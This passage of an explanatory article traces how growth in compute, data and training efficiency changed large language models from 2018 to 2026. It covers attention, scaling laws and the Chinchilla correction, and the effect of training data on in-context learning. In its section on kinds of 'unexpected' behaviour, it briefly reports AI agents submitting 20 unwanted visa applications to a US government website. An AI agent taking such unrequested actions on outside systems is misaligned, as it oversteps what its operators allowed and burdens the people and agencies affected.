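# How more compute, more data and more efficient methods led to unexpected behaviour in large language models, 2018 to 2026

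## What a large language model is and how it grew after 2018

A large language model is a computer program that predicts and produces text. It is built around a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by running the network over an enormous amount of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and so do the "agents" that write software or use websites with little supervision.

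Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google presented in 2017. In June 2018 the American company OpenAI released GPT-1, its first language model of this kind. Over the next eight years developers trained successors with up to several million times as much computing power, on far more text and with better methods. The models' prediction error fell smoothly as computing power and training text increased. Their abilities and behaviour changed less evenly, and some of the changes surprised their developers. Researchers still disagree about how far growth itself caused these surprises and how well anyone could have foreseen them.

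### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process a text, separate software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common way to build the list of possible tokens is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rarer ones as several.

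If each word in the sentence "The dogs in the garden are barking" is one token, a model that has received the first five has to give every token on its list a probability of coming sixth. A good model gives "are" a high probability and "is" a low one. This is harder than it looks because the verb has to agree with the plural "dogs", while the nearest noun, "garden", is singular.

The transformer brings in that earlier word through a step called attention. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, a vector, and the network computes three further vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. The prediction of the sixth token starts from the position of the fifth, "garden". There the network compares the query of "garden" with the key of each token so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

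weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i, d is how many numbers each of these vectors contains, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. Suppose the comparison inside "exp" comes to 3 for "dogs", 1 for "garden" and 0 for each of the other three tokens. The formula then gives "dogs" a weight of about 0.78, "garden" about 0.11 and the rest about 0.04 each. The network mixes the five value vectors in these proportions and adds the mixture to the vector at "garden". That vector now carries information from "dogs", including the fact that it is plural.

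An attention head does this. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with many heads that work in parallel and compute queries, keys and values in their own way. After each attention step, a small network processes each position separately. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had twelve layers of twelve heads and could take in about a thousand tokens at once. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

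Heads learn to link a verb to its subject during training, without anyone programming them to. The numbers that produce the queries, keys and values are parameters, as are those in the small networks between the attention steps. They all start out random. During training the model predicts the next token, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If it gave "are" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. If it gave 0.1, the penalty is 2.30, the same as for a random guess among ten equally likely tokens. The training software then works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the penalty, and makes that change. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens. It never reaches zero, because text is only partly predictable ("were" would have fit as well as "are").

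The text itself supplies the right answer every time, so no person has to label anything. That let developers train on trillions of tokens.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Given an exam question, it may well write a second one, because exam questions often come in lists.

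Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT this way in early 2022, and in November it released ChatGPT, which was built on a later variant of GPT-3. Since 2024, post-training has often included a long stage of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

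Two models can have the same size and pretraining and still behave very differently. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a month later. Both have 671 billion parameters, and R1 is V3 with more post-training, so neither the number of parameters nor the pretraining text can explain anything R1 can do that V3 cannot. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by the research group Epoch AI, counts the two as one model because only V3 needed a new training run from the beginning.

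Such clean pairs are rare. A new commercial model may differ from its predecessor in size, training text and post-training at the same time, and the company may not disclose any of these details. In that case, an improvement from one version to the next is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

### Compute, data and efficiency

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a transformer, it is approximately six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates the corrections. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Using more chips finishes the same run sooner but doesn't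 change the count. Training compute also excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, which matters for reasoning models because they can write at length before they reply.

The data are the text a model trains on, measured in tokens. A developer can train a model on the same text many times, so the number of tokens processed can be larger than the number in the collection. The content of the text also matters, and it can't be summarized in a single number.

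Efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explained it in terms of "compute multipliers" in a November 2026 video for investors, which the programmer Simon Willison transcribed. If a model of a certain quality takes 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold multiplier lets the developer train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train one that would previously have needed 400. Brown said that multipliers from separate discoveries multiply together. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains. Brown's figures were only an illustration for people Anthropic hoped would buy its shares, so they don't show how fast the company's methods improve.

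Interpreting a recent model's parameter count requires knowing whether it is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains many small networks, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them, so most parameters are not used for any given token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and the rule of six applies to the 37 billion.

### From GPT-1 to the models of late 2026

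The main figures for the early models are public or easy to reconstruct. OpenAI withheld them for GPT-4, and most leading developers have since done the same. The GPT-4 figure below is Epoch AI's estimate, based on the probable hardware and length of the training run, and Epoch AI marks it as low in precision. Figures marked "calculated" come from applying the rule of six to active parameters and pretraining tokens only.

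| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 0.117 billion | unknown | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 10 billion in the collection | 2.4 × 10²¹ (estimate) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (Google DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
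| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |
| o1 (OpenAI), first reasoning model | September 2024 | undisclosed | undisclosed | no usable estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1, early open reasoning model | January 2025 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion (for V3) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (calculated, V3 only) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August 2026 | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ (calculated) |
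| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | September to November 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |

Training GPT-2 used far more compute than a single pass over 10 billion tokens requires, which implies that the model trained on the same text many times. Chinchilla has fewer than half as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on almost five times as many tokens. A new scaling law led to this shift towards more data per parameter.

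From GPT-1 to GPT-4, compute grew about 240,000-fold. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, puts each step between GPT generations at roughly a hundredfold. The figures in the table give 28-fold, 130-fold and 67-fold. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern, which would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-4.5 had come out that February with about three times the compute of GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate, and many observers found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter he believed OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. This is an outsider's view of OpenAI's private judgement, but it is consistent with other evidence that larger models were no longer reliably better by 2025.

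Estimates of training compute for newer models are uncertain. Where a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often infers the compute from a model's benchmark scores. When the group tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates cannot be used as evidence that more compute raises scores, because the method already relies on that relationship. The group does not use it for reasoning models such as o1, because the extra compute they use while answering raises their scores. In its main database, Epoch AI considers "confident" entries accurate to within a factor of 3 and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30.

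The largest training runs kept growing into 2025. Epoch AI estimated that their compute grew by a factor of 4.6 a year, and named Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimated that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

What happened afterwards is less clear. In late 2026 Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with at most 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and often much less. On the discussion site LessWrong, the pseudonymous user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) described this as bad news for treaties that would rely on monitoring large computing centres. If Anthropic's statement is right, some of the strongest models of 2026 used less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, and better methods, data and post-training must account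 for much of their advantage.

A reply to backslashN pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions, and the likeliest are the most powerful Claude models, Mythos and Fable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total supply of computing power. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* calculated that 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Both figures show how much computing power Anthropic could have used and are poor evidence of how much it did use. Guesses about the models' size are no more reliable. The Financial Times reported industry estimates of about 5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5, and guesses for GPT-5 in the same LessWrong comment thread ranged from 300 billion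 to 2 trillion.

The world's stock of computing power grew throughout this period. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Such a budget covers experiments and answering users as well as the final training run of a new model.

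The table contains another sign that compute alone is an incomplete guide to a model's capability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's calculated compute is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model from three years earlier. Even if both figures are off by a factor of two, much of the progress between the two models came from something other than pretraining compute.

### Three senses of "unexpected"

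Writers on language models call a behaviour "unexpected" or "surprising" for at least three reasons, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A behaviour may be unexpected because nobody trained the model for it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, yet the model could translate a sentence after seeing a few translated examples in its prompt. Its training was not entirely free of translation, though, because a large collection of web text is bound to include some passages alongside their translations.

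A behaviour may also be one that nobody could have predicted from smaller models. In a passage from September 2026 that Willison quotes, Anthropic's security researchers describe giving several models 100 randomly chosen tasks in which the goal was to exploit a flaw in a program and take over its execution. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 6% of its attempts and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 4%. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 did not succeed once, so a forecaster with only their scores would have had no trend to extrapolate. Such an improvement need not be an effect of size, however. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both have 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and trained on similar amounts of text (28.5 and 30 trillion tokens), so the difference between them probably comes from other parts of their training.

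Finally, a behaviour may be one that nobody wanted. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that AI agents belonging to Anthropic had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

A behaviour can be unexpected in one of these senses and ordinary in the others. The visa applications were unexpected only in being unwanted, since developers train agents to fill in web forms and weaker agents can do it too. GPT-3's translations were welcome, and if translation quality rises steadily from small models to large ones, a forecaster can also predict it from the small ones, even though no developer trained for it. A company can also set out to build a model that finds flaws in software and succeed, without having been able to tell from its smaller models when that ability would appear.

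## How compute and data lower a model's prediction error

Before training a large model, a developer can estimate its final loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, using a formula fitted to smaller models. The method comes mainly from two studies, published in 2020 and 2022. Both found that loss falls smoothly as parameters and tokens increase, but they disagreed about how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more training tokens. Developers followed the 2020 study's advice for about two years, but it turned out to be wrong.

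### The laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, followed a power law in each input as long as the others were not limiting. It was proportional to N^−0.076 for the number of parameters N, to D^−0.095 for the number of tokens D and to C^−0.050 for training compute C.

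In a power law, every doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, whether the model had a million parameters or a billion. A power law forms a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and some of these lines extended over more than seven orders of magnitude. With the number of parameters fixed, the shape of the network had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

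A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more training text, because training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with a hundred times the compute should build a model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Developers acted on this conclusion with GPT-3, Jurassic, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, which had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters and were all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

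Kaplan and colleagues knew that loss could not keep falling along their straight lines forever, because text is partly unpredictable. They also noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large scale, where the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss that their data formula allowed for so little text. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with close to that much compute within about two years.

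### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. Smaller models lacked capacity, and larger ones used up the budget before they had processed enough text. The best model size (N) and the best number of training tokens (D) both grew roughly as the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is therefore about ten times as large and trained on about ten times as much text.

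They also fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The formula makes it clear why parameters and tokens should grow together. More parameters shrink only the term A/N^a, so a developer who adds nothing else can never bring the loss below E + B/D^b. To find the best division of a budget, replace D with C/6N and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. This happens where

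a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The best number of parameters N therefore grows with compute C as C^(b/(a+b)), and the best number of training tokens D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both exponents are one half. The published values of a and b give exponents of 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for tokens.

DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives these losses:

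| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| A/N^a | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| B/D^b | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (from unrounded terms) | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from training on too little text. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its additional training tokens lower it by 0.088. The net reduction of 0.057 means that Chinchilla assigns the correct next token a probability about 6% higher on geometric average. Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget explains little of this reduction. Gopher's predicted loss would still have been 1.98 if it had trained on 350 billion tokens, which would have made the budgets equal.

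Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of documents. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer and a better training algorithm. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's training data, four times as large as Gopher's, was more likely to include the test passages. They also had only these two large runs to compare.

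The constants DeepMind published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical run. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

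With the new constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, so the predicted advantage shrinks by about half. The new constants also reverse a prediction about an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens. Under the old constants, its loss would be higher than Chinchilla's (1.941 against 1.937), but under the new ones it would be lower (1.949 against 1.974).

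The correction still strengthened the practical rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The published constants imply about 70, which conflicted with DeepMind's other methods and with the 20 it had used for Chinchilla, while the corrected constants give about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that DeepMind's reported parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those they calculated from the models' dimensions. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio was about 20 each time. When they deliberately distorted the counts, the ratio stayed steady as compute grew if they multiplied every count by a constant, but drifted if they added a constant to every count.

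Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. By the rule of six, this took more compute than training Chinchilla, yet the corrected formula predicts a higher loss (2.02) if the text is of the same kind. But the Llama model has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters, so it costs much less to run for each user.

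### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which the training software changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it until the end of the run. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every run, so losses measured partway through came from models whose learning rate was still high. Those losses may have made training on less text look worse than it was.

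Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the method step by step. The table gives the exponent relating the best model size to compute, for two collections of web text. Kaplan's exponent was 0.88, or 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size, and Hoffmann's was about 0.5.

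| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Leaving out the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up lasted almost 1.6 billion tokens, which is more text than a small model ideally needs for its entire training. Small models had to complete the warm-up anyway, so the amount of text a model needs seemed to grow very slowly with its size. The batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates, was also too large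 for small models, which received only a few hundred updates.

The learning rate made little difference to the exponent. The last row matches Hoffmann's result even though the learning rate never falls, so his team gave the wrong explanation for a correct rule.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used the Chinchilla formula to try to reproduce Kaplan's result. Kaplan's team had left the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a vector, out of its count. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, this table adds roughly as many again. Pearce and Song simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used and counted their parameters Kaplan's way. The exponent came out at 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five tiny models, for which the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and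 0.74 without the embeddings.

The two explanations overlap, but Pearce and Song did not identify the overlong warm-up. Both trace the disagreement to choices that matter less as models grow, which is a good reason to trust the Chinchilla rule at large scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives the older type of explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to the use of early, unfinished stretches of training. That explanation is hard to reconcile with these experiments.

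### Scaling laws in very small models

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that poor method can also hide a real law in small models. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on models of up to 268 million. For each model size, they tried randomly chosen configurations of hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate.

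With 4 configurations per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the best results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law clearly appeared but made poor predictions for larger models, and with 256 the law was accurate. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, which suggests the counting method matters less than Pearce and Song found. However, Lourie and colleagues judged how well the formula fits and predicts the loss, not how it divides a compute budget.

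Small models need such a long search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries on the smallest model therefore have only a 28% chance of including one that good. That margin is also wide. At about four characters per token, it equals nearly 0.3 in the units used for Gopher and Chinchilla, about five times the predicted difference between them. Comparing a badly tuned small model with a larger one can therefore exaggerate the effect of size, because larger models perform well across a wider range of settings.

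The search takes relatively little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses about as much as 65,000 runs with 4 million. But a law fitted to small models is reliable only for models of similar size. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent sets of runs, the curves agreed within the tested range but diverged beyond it, because the estimates of E varied widely.

They met the same problem when they compared two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they normalize the numbers passing through the network. Near the tested sizes, the fitted curve for pre-norm gave lower error. If each design had its own value of E, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm in larger models, but if both shared one value, pre-norm stayed ahead.

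### Why the loss follows a power law

Researchers have not agreed on why the loss follows a power law. One proposal is based on the limited space a network has for representing concepts. In Chinchilla, each token's vector contains 8,192 numbers, and this count is called the model's width. The vocabulary alone has about 32,000 tokens, and text deals with many more concepts than that. A space of width m has at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more than m things, their directions have to overlap and each one slightly interferes with the others. This is called superposition.

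In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the effect in a toy model that compresses a long list of features, some common and some rare, into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. They controlled how many features the model represented by adjusting a training setting that shrinks or enlarges its parameters.

When the model represented only the most common features, its loss depended on the total frequency of the features it ignored, so the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When the model represented all the features and let them overlap, the loss was proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns.

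Doubling the width of the toy model halves the disturbance, because the disturbance is proportional to the squared overlap of two random directions, and that overlap shrinks as dimensions are added. If the axes of an m-dimensional space are turned so that one direction lies along an axis, the squared overlap is the square of the other direction's coordinate along that axis. The squares of that direction's m coordinates add up to 1, so the squared overlap is 1/m on average.

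Real models come close to this prediction. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the token vectors in the last layer fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). In the Chinchilla models, this part of the loss fell as 1/N^0.35, where N is the number of parameters. Since N grew as m^2.52, the loss fell with width as 1/m^(0.88 ± 0.06).

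This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because an exponent near 1 could have other causes and the toy model has no attention or stack of layers. A real transformer also makes errors in those layers, and Liu and colleagues expect such errors to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly made models deeper instead of wider. They did not study how the loss depends on the amount of data.

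Other researchers look for the cause in language itself. According to Zipf's law, word frequencies follow a power law. If skill frequencies do too, and a model learns the common skills first, its loss will also fall as a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calls this a popular suggestion and questions whether power laws in the data are needed to produce this pattern.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes the formula γ/(2β) for the data exponent, with no constants left to fit. Here γ describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text, and β describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that language statistics predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. This range matches early training,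 but later training follows an exponent of around one third. The corrected Chinchilla value of 0.37 is also much closer to one third than to the predicted range. Superposition and the statistics of language may each explain a different term of the scaling law.

### How fast training compute has grown

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers used more chips, ran them for longer and bought faster ones. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in a run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give 3.6-fold growth a year. Epoch AI measured 4.2-fold directly for the same period, and the two figures differ because many models lack data on one or more of the three factors.

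Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in compute. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would get a better result by starting later with newer ones. Epoch AI expected leading developers to reach this limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. After that, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster.

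With the corrected constants and the best division between parameters and tokens, the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.178, so five times the compute removes about a quarter of it. A model trained optimally with GPT-3's compute would have a loss of 1.99, and one with 10,000 times as much would reach 1.85. This assumes that the developer can find enough suitable text and that methods stay as they were in 2022. The second estimate also extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and its avoidable loss is only 0.03, no larger than the standard error of E.

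### What the laws leave out

For the same 10,000-fold increase, the typical probability of the correct next token rises from 13.6% to 15.7%. Those two numbers don't show whether the larger model can write working software.

A model can gain a skill without a visible change in its loss, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with that skill. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a hard arithmetic problem. If the loss on these tokens falls from 5 to 0.1, the probability the model gives the right answer rises from below 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only about 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve. Kaplan and colleagues recognised this problem in 2020 and compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth without revealing the inventions behind it.

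Loss is still a useful guide when developers compare models trained on the same text. Lourie and colleagues found that two transformer designs scored similarly on simple tests whenever their losses were equal. But developers cannot tell from a scaling law which abilities come with a given loss, and they need further assumptions to predict benchmark scores. Porian and colleagues noted that most abilities to learn a task from a prompt do not appear in models of the size they trained.

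A small change in loss can affect some results much more than others, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. By the formula, their losses differ by 0.03 to 0.06. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues also had each model write 25,000 passages without a prompt and used an automatic classifier to score their toxicity. The average score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, so better prediction had not made the text noticeably more or less toxic.

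## What the training data contribute

Two models with the same loss can have different abilities if they were trained on different text. A scaling law cannot show this because it includes the number of training tokens but not their content.

### Equal loss and equal ability

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of training data from the effects of model size and design. They trained models with about 420 million parameters, using two designs. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token. They trained separate models on C4 (general web pages), FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value) and part of the Pile. Including published models, they compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

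For each checkpoint they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two were related by a curve:

L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, context length or training settings left the checkpoints on the same curve. A different tokenizer or network design usually moved them only slightly, but different training text moved them to a clearly different curve. More compute therefore moves a model along the curve that its training data determine.

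The table gives losses after about 8 billion training tokens. The general figure is an average over five collections of text. MMLU contains exam questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can predict how an everyday scene continues.

| Network | Training text | General text | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
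| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages is far better at predicting exam answers and slightly worse at predicting everyday scenes. Some of the gap in exam scores on MMLU may come from layout, since a model trained on many exams has also learned the format of the answers.

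A model's loss on correct answers can fall without the model getting more answers right. One Mamba model's loss followed the curve, but the model never beat random guessing on a set of hard science questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only small models themselves, and they cite one unusual method that does change the relationship, which is adding layers gradually during training.

Lourie and colleagues warn that loss is not a reliable guide to ability when the training data change. A developer therefore can't choose between two text collections by picking the one that gives the lower loss. Even when the data stay the same, the developer still has to test one model with a given loss to find out what it can do.

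### Clustered and rare items

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. For example, GPT-3 could translate after seeing a few examples. Chan, Santoro and colleagues investigated whether this ability comes from the statistical properties of text in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They used pictures instead of words so they could vary one property at a time.

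Chan and colleagues gave small transformers eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. The characters came from about 1,600 classes, and each class kept its label throughout training, so a model could always succeed by memorizing labels. In some sequences, which they called bursty, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could also find the label in the context.

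To see which method a model had learned, they showed it four examples from each of two classes that were absent from training, with the classes labelled 0 and 1 at random. The model could not have memorised these labels, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Models did better than that only if their training data had both many bursty sequences and many rare classes. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, improved in-context learning. So did giving a class several possible labels and using only one of them within each sequence.

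Ordinary text has all of these properties. A surname that is rare in the language as a whole may occur ten times in one news article, and an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning throughout a passage.

The same conditions made the models worse at memorizing, but a language model needs to memorize as well as use context. Chan and colleagues got both abilities by making some classes much more common than others. They made the frequency of the x-th most common class proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 1, the second most common class appears half as often as the first, and the third appears a third as often. With this distribution, the model memorized the common classes and still used context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues treated the match as a coincidence and noted that the best value of α could differ under other training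 conditions.

The training data alone were not enough to produce lasting in-context learning. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, never did better than guessing on the new classes, even with the same data and as many parameters. Some transformers used the context at first but relied more on what they had memorised as training went on. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites at least three later studies of this shift.

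### The number of different tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of different tasks, M, in a transformer's training data. Each task was defined by a hidden list w of eight numbers. Each example consisted of eight random inputs x and a target y = w · x + noise, and the transformer had to predict each of 16 targets from the examples before it. Every training sequence used one task from the fixed set of M.

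A model can solve this in two ways. It can memorize the M tasks and average them, giving task i a weight proportional to

exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²)

where Sᵢ is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it can use ridge regression, a general method that works for any task, by looking for the list w that minimizes

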